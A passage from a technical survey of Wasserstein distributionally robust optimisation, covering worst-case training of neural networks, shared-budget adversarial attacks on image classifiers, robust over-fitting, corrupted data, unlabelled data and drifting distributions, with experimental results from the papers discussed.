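where s is the max-sliced distance between P and Q. If the absolute slopes add up to 3 and ρ is that sum, a shift of s = 0.1 raises the bound by 0.4. If they add up to 1, it raises the bound by 0.2. A penalty on the slopes therefore limits the possible damage from a shift even when the modeller does not know s.

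If the source of the data does not change, a radius that never shrinks permanently raises the ordinary loss. In the two-point regression of the previous section, a radius of 0.5 raised that loss from 1 to 1.33, and a larger sample with the same pattern would not remove the increase. Lam's theorem assumes that the source stays the same, so it does not show whether protection against a change is worth the increase.

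The modeller also has to choose s, and the obvious way is to measure the distance between past data sets. With the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the curse of dimensionality is a problem here too. Two samples of 1,000 points from the same uniform distribution over ten features are on average at least 0.228 apart. A modeller who mistook that distance for a real shift would choose far too large a radius. The modeller could detect the mistake by comparing the figure with the distance between two random halves of one data set of 2,000 points.

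## Training neural networks against worst-case distributions

The exact results of the previous sections do not cover neural networks. A network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so the adversary's payoff can have many peaks, often in thousands of dimensions. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the highest peak is NP-hard for networks made of ReLUs, common units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reduce worst-case training to an exact convex problem for linear models and for kernel methods, which fit linear models to transformed inputs. For neural networks they give only an approximation, which adds a convex penalty to ordinary training.

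### Fixing the price of transport

Strong duality expresses the robust loss as a minimum over λ, the price the adversary pays per unit of squared distance. Sinha and colleagues skip that minimisation. They choose λ in advance and train the model to minimise

(1/N) Σ max over z of { ℓ(θ, z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖² },

where the adversary may change inputs but not labels. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a training point zᵢ and start the search at z = zᵢ.
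2. Move z a short way along the gradient of the payoff ℓ(θ, z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖². Repeat this, 15 times in their experiments.
3. Take an ordinary training step on θ, using the loss at the final z instead of at zᵢ.

Step 3 can treat the best z as fixed, even though it depends on θ, because a small change in z at a peak barely changes the payoff. This method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

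The search in step 2 is reliable when λ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If λ is above L/2, the penalty curves downwards more sharply than the loss can curve upwards, so the payoff has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. In the two-point example with a slope of 1, the loss (1 + t)² has L = 2, so the condition is λ > 1, as found earlier. The gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero, so ReLU networks have no finite L, and Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units.

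With a fixed penalty on moving the points, the modeller cannot set the radius δ directly. The radius is the root mean square distance that the points move, and it changes as the model learns. In the two-point example, a penalty of 3 corresponds to a radius of 0.5 when the slope is 1. Training with that penalty lowers the slope to 0.70 and the radius to 0.29. The result is the correct robust model for a radius of 0.29, but protection at 0.5 would have required a penalty of about 1.15.

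For any λ, the average payoff plus λδ² is an upper bound on the robust loss at every radius δ. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with an added term for sampling error, the bound also holds for the neighbourhood around the true distribution. This term shrinks like 1/√N but grows with the richness of the model family, and they concede that it can be prohibitively large for deep networks. They left the term out of their plots, where the bound still held on test data and was almost tight at the radius reached in training.

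They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with a small network of smooth units. At the penalty they chose for changing an image, the adversary's objective was concave for 98% of the training images. Their network and three others trained with different forms of adversarial training all classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, and theirs made the fewest errors under small attacks. When they halved the penalty to allow larger changes, the objective was no longer concave for over 10% of the images. The method then loses its guarantee, and other methods did better against large attacks.

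Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that, for larger networks, there may be no useful value of the penalty λ that satisfies the condition. Each input moves by the gradient of the loss at its best destination divided by 2λ, so a large λ leaves every input almost where it was. They cite upper bounds of about a million on the steepest slope of networks such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the curvature L is even harder to bound. Setting λ from such bounds would make robust training nearly identical to ordinary training.

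### Moving each point along its gradient

The other main approximation keeps the radius and assumes that it is small. Over a short distance, the loss is close to a straight line. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the i-th data point. Moving that input a distance tᵢ in the most damaging direction raises its loss by about tᵢ‖gᵢ‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm of the ground cost. The adversary wants the largest average increase, subject to an average of tᵢ^p of at most δ^p. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, the best moves are

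tᵢ = δ(‖gᵢ‖\*/G)^(q−1), with G = ((1/N) Σ ‖gᵢ‖\*^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and the robust loss is approximately the average loss plus δG. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use these moves to attack image classifiers. At order 2, δG is the gradient penalty that Gao, Chen and Kleywegt derived.

At any finite order above 1, points with larger gradients move further. For two data points with gradients of size 3 and 1, the moves are:

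| Order p | Point with gradient 3 | Point with gradient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34δ | 0.45δ |
| 3 | 1.19δ | 0.69δ |
| Infinite | δ | δ |

In the two-point regression with δ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.42, the formula gives moves of 0.68 and 0.18, the same as the exact worst case. It estimates the robust loss as 1.82, slightly below the true value of 1.87.

At infinite order, q is 1 and the exponent q − 1 is zero, so every input moves by δ regardless of the size of its gradient. If the ground cost is the largest change in any pixel, each pixel value goes up or down by δ, depending on the sign of its partial derivative. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and others introduced in 2015. Madry and others later repeated it in smaller steps, pulling back any input that had moved further than δ. Their version, projected gradient descent, is the usual attack in adversarial training.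 Adversarial training is therefore the infinite-order case of the method.

The approximation requires a loss of limited steepness and an order above 1. Its error becomes negligible relative to δ as δ shrinks, but the theorem gives no value of δ that is small enough. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) applies the same formula to trading strategies and proves that an adversary who is not allowed to split data points does equally well to this level of accuracy.

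### What a shared budget changes

Suppose two correctly classified images lie 0.5δ and 1.3δ from the nearest input that the network would misclassify. An adversary who may move each image by at most δ can change only the first prediction. At order 2, the limit is instead that the squared moves average at most δ² across the images. Moving both images far enough to be misclassified gives an average of (0.25δ² + 1.69δ²)/2 = 0.97δ², so the adversary can change both predictions.

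Bai and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. With a limit of 8/255 on each image, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the networks' average accuracy was 57.7%. With an order-2 budget of the same size, it was 45.5%. When they measured changes by straight-line distance, with δ = 1/2, average accuracy was 75.8% with the per-image limit and 61.7% with the order-2 budget.

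The attack works only with a suitable loss. With a standard attack loss and an order-2 budget of 8/255, average accuracy was still 79.0%, because the attack used some of its budget on images that the networks already misclassified. Bai and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero for those images, which leaves more of the budget for the others.

Two networks that are about equally good at resisting attacks of 8/255 on each image can differ widely once the budget is shared, as this pair from RobustBench does:

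| Attack size | First network, limit per image | First network, shared budget | Second network, limit per image | Second network, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 92.2% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| 2/255 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| 4/255 | 82.8% | 70.4% | 80.1% | 73.3% |
| 8/255 | 66.6% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 59.3% |

In the same experiments, Bai and colleagues used the first-order approximation to estimate a lower bound on each network's accuracy under attack. For most types of network this took about half a second per 100 images, while AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, took three minutes or more. The estimates were reliable for small attacks, but at 8/255 some of the supposed lower bounds were higher than the network's accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues explain that most of the networks' losses are no longer close to linear at that distance, so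 the approximation underestimates the damage.

### One training step with a shared budget

The 2023 paper proposed training methods but did not test them. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained networks against an order-2 adversary with a radius of 8/255. They prefer this to using a fixed penalty λ, because a given λ may be far from the right value for the chosen radius.

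Because the images share one budget, how far each should move depends on the gradients of all the others, but networks train on small batches, here of 512 images. Bai and colleagues therefore give each batch its own radius, in proportion to the size of its gradients. If the network did not change between batches, the batch budgets would together equal the budget for the whole training set. In the pseudocode below, ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, RMS is the root mean square over the images, f(x) is the network's prediction and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

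```
Given: a batch of images x_i with labels y_i, weights θ,
       radius δ, attack step α = δ/20, learning rate τ

G    ← RMS of ‖g‖ over a random tenth of the training set
G_B  ← RMS of ‖g_i‖ over the batch
δ_B  ← δ · G_B / G

x'_i ← x_i for every image in the batch
repeat 20 times:
    g_i  ← gradient of the attack loss at x'_i
    G_B  ← RMS of ‖g_i‖ over the batch
    x'_i ← x'_i + α · sign(g_i) · ‖g_i‖ / G_B
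    D    ← RMS of the largest pixel change in each image
    if D > δ_B:
        x'_i ← x_i + (δ_B / D) · (x'_i − x_i)

θ ← θ − τ · gradient with respect to θ of the batch average of
        CE(f(x_i), y_i) + 6 · CE(f(x_i), f(x'_i))
```

The last line comes from TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. Its first term rewards correct predictions on unaltered images, and its second penalises predictions that change under attack. The attack uses the loss that is zero for misclassified images, which would be useless for updating the weights because its gradient is zero on exactly the images the network still has to learn.

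Bai and colleagues did not train networks from scratch. They took five from RobustBench, either added a little noise to all the weights or reset the last layer, and trained for up to 20 more passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used another 10,000 images to pick the best pass, a precaution against over-fitting. Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust over-fitting, in which robust loss keeps falling on the training data but not on new data. Test accuracies before and after were:

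| Data used to train the original network | Unaltered images | Limit of 8/255 per image | Shared budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| With external images (2020) | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| With 20 million synthetic images (first network, 2023) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
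| With 20 million synthetic images (second network, 2023) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

All five networks improved by 1 to 10 percentage points in accuracy against the shared-budget attack, but lost 1 to 4 points on unaltered images. The three originally trained on extra data also became worse at resisting attacks with a limit per image. Bai and colleagues suggest that avoiding this may require training from scratch against both attacks at once, which would take much more computing.

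These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The networks were tested against the same kind of 20-step attack used in training, and stronger attacks might find more errors. The table also reports the best of eight training settings for each network, which can inflate the results through the optimizer's curse. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from sharing the budget, because the comparison is with the original networks rather than with networks given the same extra training against a per-image attack.

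### When gradient ascent finds the wrong peak

When the penalty is low enough to allow substantial changes, the fixed-penalty method is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with two data points, a penalty of 3, and a loss with one high peak and one lower one. Gradient ascent moves the first point to the lower peak, where its penalized loss is 126, and the second to the higher peak. The first point's penalized loss would have been 415 if it had moved to the same place as the second. The average penalized loss found by the search is therefore 259, while the true maximum is at least 403.

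They propose two repairs. The first pools the results of gradient ascent across a batch. After each round, every image moves to whichever destination in the batch gives it the highest payoff, and continues from there. They prove that this comes as close as desired to the true worst case, for any penalty on distance, if the batch is large enough. The proof offers little reassurance for images, because a batch of 256 covers almost none of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

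The other repair trains a second network to choose all the moves. This network is designed so that swapping destinations between images cannot reduce the total squared distance they move. Moves chosen by plain gradient ascent often lack this property, but a true worst case must have it, because otherwise the adversary could produce the same altered images with a smaller total squared distance.

Other methods move each data point to several places instead of one. The smoothed Sinkhorn version spreads these destinations at random, by an amount the modeller chooses. In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a smoothing level of 0.01 improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but at a level of 1 the accuracy on unaltered images fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes attacks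 that divide each point's probability among several altered versions of it. As with other attacks, the loss under such an attack is only a lower bound on the robust loss, because a worse attack may exist.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared their repairs with older methods on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, then for 50 more passes through the data with each robust method, using a penalty coefficient of 30 for methods that needed one. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, which could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes, and on test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

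| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack | Newer photographs | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Fixed price, plain gradient ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| Fixed price, shared destinations | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Fixed price, second network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

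With plain gradient ascent, the fixed-penalty method did slightly worse under attack than adversarial training, but the test favours adversarial training because it limits the change to each image separately. Both repairs to the search did better than either method, which suggests that the quality of the search matters more than the choice between a fixed penalty and a fixed limit. The repairs took about three times as long as plain gradient ascent. The table has one result per method and no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

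Ordinary training was still the most accurate on the newer photographs, by 4.5 percentage points over the best robust method, and it also did best on a second new set, CIFAR-10.2. On corrupted images, it did better than the shared-destinations method at the mildest of five corruption levels (91.5% against 89.3%) but worse at the most severe (68.4% against 74.5%).

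## Robust over-fitting, corrupted data and implausible worst cases

Robust training can fail even when the search for the worst case works perfectly. The model can over-fit to altered versions of the training data, and a few corrupted points can centre the neighbourhood on the wrong distribution. The neighbourhood can also contain so many unrealistic distributions that a classifier cannot make confident predictions. Researchers have proposed fixes for all three problems, but most of these fixes need extra data or assumptions.

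### Over-fitting to the altered data

An adversary who alters the training data still starts from the same N points, so a network can learn to resist changes to those points but not to new ones. This is called robust over-fitting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Rice, Wong and Kolter with drawing attention to the problem in 2020. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and then declines as training continues. Regularisation and training on edited copies of the images did no better than stopping at the peak.

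Liu and colleagues found the same decline with a Wasserstein neighbourhood of order 1. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, three times with this method and three times with adversarial training, and attacked it with changes of up to 8/255 per image. Accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 53.2% to 46.6% by the end of training with the Wasserstein neighbourhood, and from 52.9% to 45.2% with adversarial training, so the Wasserstein neighbourhood reduced the drop by only about one percentage point.

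They blame sampling error. The modeller sets the radius to match the attacks expected, and no change of 8/255 turns one photograph into a photograph of something else. The neighbourhood therefore does not allow for all the images that the sample happens to lack. Their repair gives the adversary a second allowance, γ, measured by the KL divergence. The new neighbourhood contains every distribution Q for which some Q′ satisfies

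W_p(Q′, P̂) ≤ δ and KL(Q′, Q) ≤ γ,

where KL(Q′, Q) is the average under Q′ of the logarithm of Q′/Q. The adversary first moves the data to Q′ and then reweights the result to get Q. Because Q comes second in the divergence, the adversary may also put a share of up to 1 − e^(−γ) of the probability anywhere. For γ = 0.1 this is 9.5%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the robust loss of every model is at least its expected loss on new data, with a probability of at least

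1 − e^(−γN) (4/η)^m, where η = (δ/(D + 1))^p.

D is the largest distance between two possible data points, and m is the number of balls of radius η needed to cover all possible data. The guarantee does not depend on the model's number of parameters.

The guarantee requires a lot of data because m grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the data fill a square with sides of length 1, and the distance between two points is the larger of their two coordinate differences. With p = 1, δ = 8/255 and γ = 0.1, m is 32² = 1,024, and the guaranteed probability is above zero only with more than about 57,000 data points. In k dimensions m is 32^k. Liu and colleagues reply that real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, and cite an estimate of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10. But m would then be about 10³⁹, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. On that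 estimate, the guaranteed probability is not above zero for their own experiments, so the case for the method rests on the experimental results.

In training, they simplify the problem. They alter the images by gradient ascent and then choose the worst weights within each batch, without putting probability anywhere else. If half of a batch has a high loss and half a low one, γ = 0.1 lets the adversary raise the combined weight of the high-loss half to 71%. For small γ, the reweighted loss is close to the average loss plus √(2γ) times the standard deviation of the losses, much like the upper end of a confidence interval. Test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

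| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack, best pass | Under attack, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| KL allowance with a limit per image | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| KL allowance with Wasserstein | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 82.7% | 53.5% | 51.1% |

Adding the KL allowance to Wasserstein training roughly halved the drop in accuracy from the best training pass to the last, from 6.6 percentage points to 3.4. The drop shrank from 7.3 points to 5.9 on CIFAR-100, and from 6.8 to 2.6 with a larger network on CIFAR-10. Final accuracy improved less under AutoAttack, from 42.8% to 44.1%.

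However, plain Wasserstein training stopped at its best pass gives a more robust network than training with the KL allowance does at any stage. Finding the best pass requires validation data, and the best-pass figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the test images, but this applies to every row. TRADES also did better than the new method on both the best pass and the last. The KL allowance is therefore most useful to someone who cannot tell when to stop training.

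A larger allowance reduces over-fitting further but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 84.8% to 80.4% when γ rose from 0 to 0.2. According to the theory, the training radius should also be somewhat larger than the radius of the attacks expected in use. Training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 44.1% to 46.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.3% to 76.3%.

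### A second ball around related data

The KL allowance makes the neighbourhood larger. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, use extra data to make it smaller. They study logistic regression when an attacker may change each input by up to α after training. The worst attack turns the logistic loss into

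log(1 + exp(−y θ·x + α‖θ‖\*)),

where the label y is 1 or −1. This loss is still convex and no steeper than before, so the order-1 results for logistic regression still apply. The modeller can therefore guard against attacks and sampling error at once, by training on this loss over a Wasserstein ball around the data.

A ball that allows fully for sampling error has to be large, so Selvi and colleagues restrict the adversary to distributions that also lie in a second ball, drawn around auxiliary data. The auxiliary data come from a related source, such as another region or a program that generates synthetic records.

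Suppose all the training data are at 0 and all the auxiliary data are at 1, with an order-1 ball of radius 0.8 around the first and one of radius 0.5 around the second. With the first ball alone, the adversary can make the average anything from −0.8 to 0.8. With both balls, the average must be between 0.5 and 0.8. If the two radii added up to less than 1, no distribution would lie in both balls. If the second radius were 1.8 or more, the second ball would contain all of the first and have no effect.

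The second radius has to cover the sampling error in the auxiliary data plus the distance between the two sources. That distance is usually unknown, so Selvi and colleagues choose both radii by cross-validation. If the auxiliary data don't help, cross-validation can pick a radius so large that they have no effect, as it did for one of the data sets in their paper.

The exact problem is NP-hard even with one training point and one auxiliary point, so the method instead solves a convex problem that gives an upper bound on the robust loss. This convex problem needs constraints for every combination of a training point, an auxiliary point and a label, or two million for two data sets of 1,000 points each.

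They tested the method on ten small public data sets, with 24 to 690 training examples each, and on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, with 1,000 training images from MNIST. The auxiliary data were synthetic for the ten data sets and 1,000 images by other writers for the digits. The table gives error rates on test data, and its first two columns are averages over the ten data sets.

| Training method | Ten data sets, no attack | Ten data sets, attack of 0.05 | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack of 8/255 |
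|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.9% | 23.2% | 1.55% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 18.9% | 21.7% | 1.55% | 2.60% |
| Adversarial training on both sets of data | 15.8% | 19.3% | 1.19% | 2.38% |
| Ball around the training data | 14.4% | 17.8% | 0.64% | 2.20% |
| Two intersected balls | 13.2% | 16.3% | 0.53% | 1.95% |

The intersected balls had the lowest error in every column, but most of the improvement over adversarial training came from the ball around the training data. Selvi and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of enlarging the radius of adversarial training. This helped less than the single order-1 ball, with an error of 0.72% on the digits without an attack.

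The test favours the auxiliary data because, on the ten data sets, the generator of the synthetic records learned from three times as many real examples as the classifier did. When the experimenters reversed these proportions, the advantage nearly vanished on one data set, with an error of 8.9% for the intersected balls, 9.0% for adversarial training on both sets of data and 9.4% for the single ball. A modeller who holds the real records would do better to train on them. The method makes more sense when privacy rules or distance from the source leave the modeller with only an imperfect substitute.

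### A few corrupted points

The repairs so far assume that the training data are not corrupted. If some of the data are corrupted, the KL allowance can make matters worse. For example, when γ = 0.1 and 1% of the points have far higher losses than the rest, the adversary can raise the combined weight of those points to 13%.

Plain Wasserstein neighbourhoods are also vulnerable to corrupted data. Suppose every borrower earns about $50,000, but a lender has recorded one income in a hundred in cents, as 5,000,000. The order-1 distance between the recorded and true incomes is 0.01 × $4.95 million, or $49,500. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains one in which 99% of borrowers earn $500, while a smaller ball excludes the true distribution. At order 2 the distance is $495,000, so the ball's radius would have to be ten times as large.

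Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, replace the Wasserstein distance with one that forgives a share ε of the probability. If P̃ is the distribution of the recorded data, the new distance to a distribution P is

min over P′ of W_p(P′, P),

where P′ may differ from P̃ in at most a share ε of the probability. With ε = 0.01, the distance in the example drops to zero, because correcting the wrong incomes is free.

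This freedom would also let the adversary put a share ε of the probability arbitrarily far away. Nietert and colleagues therefore require every distribution in the neighbourhood to have, after rescaling, a variance of at most 1 in every direction. In one dimension, a share ε at a distance a from the rest contributes ε(1 − ε)a² to the variance, so it can shift the mean by at most √(ε/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.1 standard deviations.

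A similar term appears in their error bound. Let ρ be the size of the small errors that affect the rest of the data, and let d be the number of values recorded for each data point. At order 1, the fitted model's expected loss on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

L(ρ + √(dε) + √d·N^(−1/d)),

where L is the steepest slope of the best model's loss and the last term is for sampling error in three or more dimensions. They prove that, apart from the constant and the sampling term, no method can improve on this for every problem. Standard Wasserstein training has no such limit, since there are simple regressions in which a fixed share of corrupted points can make its excess loss as large as one likes.

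If the best model's loss depends on only k combinations of the data, the corruption term in the bound falls from √(dε) to √(kε). In linear regression k is 1, because the loss depends only on the prediction error, so for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 the term falls from 1 to 0.32. The computationally efficient version of this result covers corrupted points added to the data, but not ones that replace good data.

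**How the outliers drop out.** The algorithm starts with a rough centre z₀, which is a trimmed mean that ignores the most extreme values of each feature. It then limits the average squared distance from z₀ to σ². Duality turns the robust loss into

min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of [ λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ^p + CVaR of max over z of { ℓ(θ, z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − zᵢ‖^p } ].

The CVaR here is the average payoff over the share 1 − ε of the data points with the highest payoffs, so the adversary discards the share ε with the lowest. An outlier is likely to be discarded because it incurs a large penalty whether it stays far from the centre or moves there. If the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the whole calculation is a convex problem of finite size.

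The experiments are small and artificial. In the main one, Nietert and colleagues used absolute error to fit a linear regression to between 10 and 100 points, each with nine inputs and an outcome that was an exact linear function of them. They shifted every outcome by 0.1. They also multiplied the inputs by 8 and the original outcomes by −64 for a random tenth of the points. Under absolute error, a point's influence on the slopes is proportional to the size of its inputs, so the corrupted tenth had almost as much influence as the clean nine tenths and pushed the fit towards slopes eight times too steep and with the wrong sign.

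Over 20 runs, the outlier-robust method had a low excess loss when the assumed corrupted share was 10% or 20%, so overestimating the share did little harm. Halving or doubling ρ also made little difference. Standard Wasserstein training did much worse, but the experimenters had chosen the corruption to defeat it, and the difference was less striking in a classification test. They measured loss on the clean version of the training sample, so the results show resistance to corruption but not how well the models predict new cases.

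The modeller has to know roughly how large the small errors are, and either the share of corrupted points or the spread of the clean data. Nietert and colleagues show that without this knowledge no method can match their bound. If 1% of recorded incomes are in the millions, the modeller cannot tell from the data alone whether they are mistakes or the incomes of rich borrowers. Safe upper limits on these quantities are enough for a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as the limits rise.

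### Neighbourhoods full of implausible distributions

Even with clean data, a ball that contains the true distribution can be too large to be useful. A classifier trained on the worst case in such a ball predicts 50% for both classes. In order-1 robust logistic regression with fixed labels and equally common classes, the penalty δ‖θ‖\* makes all the slopes zero once the radius δ reaches a quarter of the distance between the class averages.

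In the earlier example, ten features are uniform between 0 and 1, and a ball around 1,000 data points needs a radius of at least 0.228 to contain the true distribution. If the label depends only on whether the first feature is above 0.5, the class averages of that feature are 0.25 and 0.75, so the slopes vanish at a radius of 0.125. A classifier trained over a ball that contains the true distribution would therefore predict 50% for every case, although the first feature determines the label.

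Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) found this on real data in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*. They trained a robust logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from a breast cancer data set. The radius with the best test performance was about 1% of the distance from the training data to the test distribution. As the radius grew, the classifier's confidence fell to 50% long before the radius reached that distance. On several data sets, a model trained for one radius also did badly under some distributions only slightly further away. Choosing a radius by validation can therefore improve predictions without protecting against distributions as far away as the true one.

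Their repair removes distributions whose features look unlike real ones. It relies on unlabelled data, which are often cheap. A hospital may have thousands of scans but a diagnosis for only a few. Every distribution in the new neighbourhood has to meet three conditions:

- it lies within δ of the labelled data;
- its features have the same distribution as the unlabelled data;
- the share of each label lies between limits that the modeller sets.

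Suppose a lender has two labelled borrowers and one feature. The borrower at 0 repaid and the one at 10 defaulted. If labels cannot change and the order is 1, ordinary robust logistic regression predicts 50% for everyone once δ reaches 2.5. Now suppose the lender also has many unlabelled borrowers, half at 1 and half at 9. The adversary must reproduce these features and can choose only which labels go with them. Putting the repayers at 1 and the defaulters at 9 gives a distribution at distance 1 from the labelled data, while the opposite arrangement is at distance 9. With δ = 3, the adversary can use the opposite arrangement for a quarter of the probability, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. The robust classifier therefore predicts repayment at 1 and default at 9, each with 75% confidence, which falls to 50% only at δ = 5. Below δ = 1, no distribution meets the conditions.

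Frogner and colleagues compared the two neighbourhoods on several public data sets, using up to 1,000 labelled cases. For each sample they set δ just large enough to include the test distribution, which a modeller could not do in practice. On all but one of the data sets, the ordinary ball produced a classifier that assigned each class a probability of 50%, with a guarantee no better than guessing. The narrower neighbourhood gave useful classifiers and guarantees on every data set, at sample sizes where the ordinary ball gave neither. This held whether the modeller knew the exact share of each label or only a 95% confidence interval estimated from the labelled cases, though knowing the exact shares could give good guarantees with fewer labels.

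The narrower neighbourhood also makes the radius easier to choose. Test performance stayed level as the radius grew, rather than peaking at a small radius, up to a point after which confidence dropped quickly. Frogner and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest radius that keeps the classifier reasonably confident. In their experiments, a radius chosen by requiring a median confidence of 70% on the unlabelled data was often large enough to include the true distribution.

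The repair gives up some of the protection that makes a Wasserstein ball attractive. Every distribution in the neighbourhood has today's features, so a lender whose future applicants differ from current ones has no guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) distinguishes this use of unlabelled data from work that protects self-training against noise in the data. In self-training, a model learns from its own predicted labels.

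### What the repairs need and cost

| Repair | Extra knowledge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL allowance (Liu and colleagues) | None, but the modeller has to tune γ | Lower accuracy on unaltered images; 13% more time than adversarial training |
| Second ball (Selvi and colleagues) | Auxiliary data, and the distance between the sources or enough data for cross-validation | Constraints for every pair of points; only an upper bound on the robust loss |
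| Outlier-robust distance (Nietert and colleagues) | The size of small errors, and the corrupted share or the spread of clean data | A larger convex problem; a weaker guarantee if the limits are too generous |
| Unlabelled data (Frogner and colleagues) | Many unlabelled cases from the source the model will face, and limits on label shares | Time per training step grows with the number of labelled cases; no protection if the features change |

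The KL allowance is the easiest repair to adopt, but early stopping is a strong alternative that takes less computation. Unlabelled data improve the guarantee most, provided that the features do not change. Of the four repairs, only the outlier-robust distance is designed for corrupted records, and the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. A modeller with several of these problems would have to combine repairs, and some of them conflict, since the KL allowance gives extra weight to the same high-loss points that an outlier-robust method may need to discard. None of the four papers tests its repair against the other three.

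## Data whose distribution changes over time

So far, the order in which the data arrived has not mattered. The empirical distribution gives a sale from three years ago the same weight as one from last week. This makes sense if the source of the data never changes, but many sources drift, meaning their distribution changes gradually.

Suppose a shop's average weekly demand rises by one unit a week. After 100 weeks, the past observations are on average 50.5 weeks older than next week's demand, so their average is about 50.5 units too low. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages. A ball around the data therefore needs a radius of at least about 50.5 to contain next week's distribution, and after 200 weeks it needs at least about 100.5. The rules for setting the radius with unchanging data would shrink it over the same period.

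Using only last week's demand would reduce the lag to one unit, but a single observation gives a very noisy estimate of the distribution. Adding older data reduces the noise, but those data come from earlier distributions, so the modeller has to decide how quickly to discount them.

### A limit on the drift per period

Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, assume that the distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ from one period to the next, in any direction. By the triangle inequality, the distribution behind an observation of age k (the latest has age 1) is at most kρ away from next period's distribution. Other DRO work on changing data usually assumes a particular kind of process, such as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

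They centre the ball on a weighted version of the data, in which the observation of age k has the weight w_k instead of 1/N. The effective sample size,

N_eff = 1 / Σ w_k²,

is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would have the same sampling noise. It is N if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single observation has all the weight. The weighted drift,

D = ( Σ w_k (kρ)^p )^(1/p),

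limits how far the use of old data can displace the centre. At order 1, D is ρ times the weighted average age of the data.

For data within a bounded range, Keehan and colleagues prove that the ball misses next period's distribution with a probability of at most

exp(−c · N_eff · (δ − D)^(2p)),

provided that the radius δ exceeds D by a large enough margin. The constant c depends on the range of the data and the order p. Drift uses up a part D of the radius, and only the remainder is available to cover sampling noise. Giving more weight to old data increases N_eff, which lowers the bound, but it also increases D, which raises it.

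### The best weights

The best weights maximise N_eff(δ − D)^(2p). At order 1, the kth most recent observation gets a weight proportional to δ − kρ, or zero if that is negative. If δ is 10ρ, the weights fall in equal steps from 9/45 (0.20) on the latest observation to 1/45 (0.02) on the ninth, and all older observations have a weight of zero.

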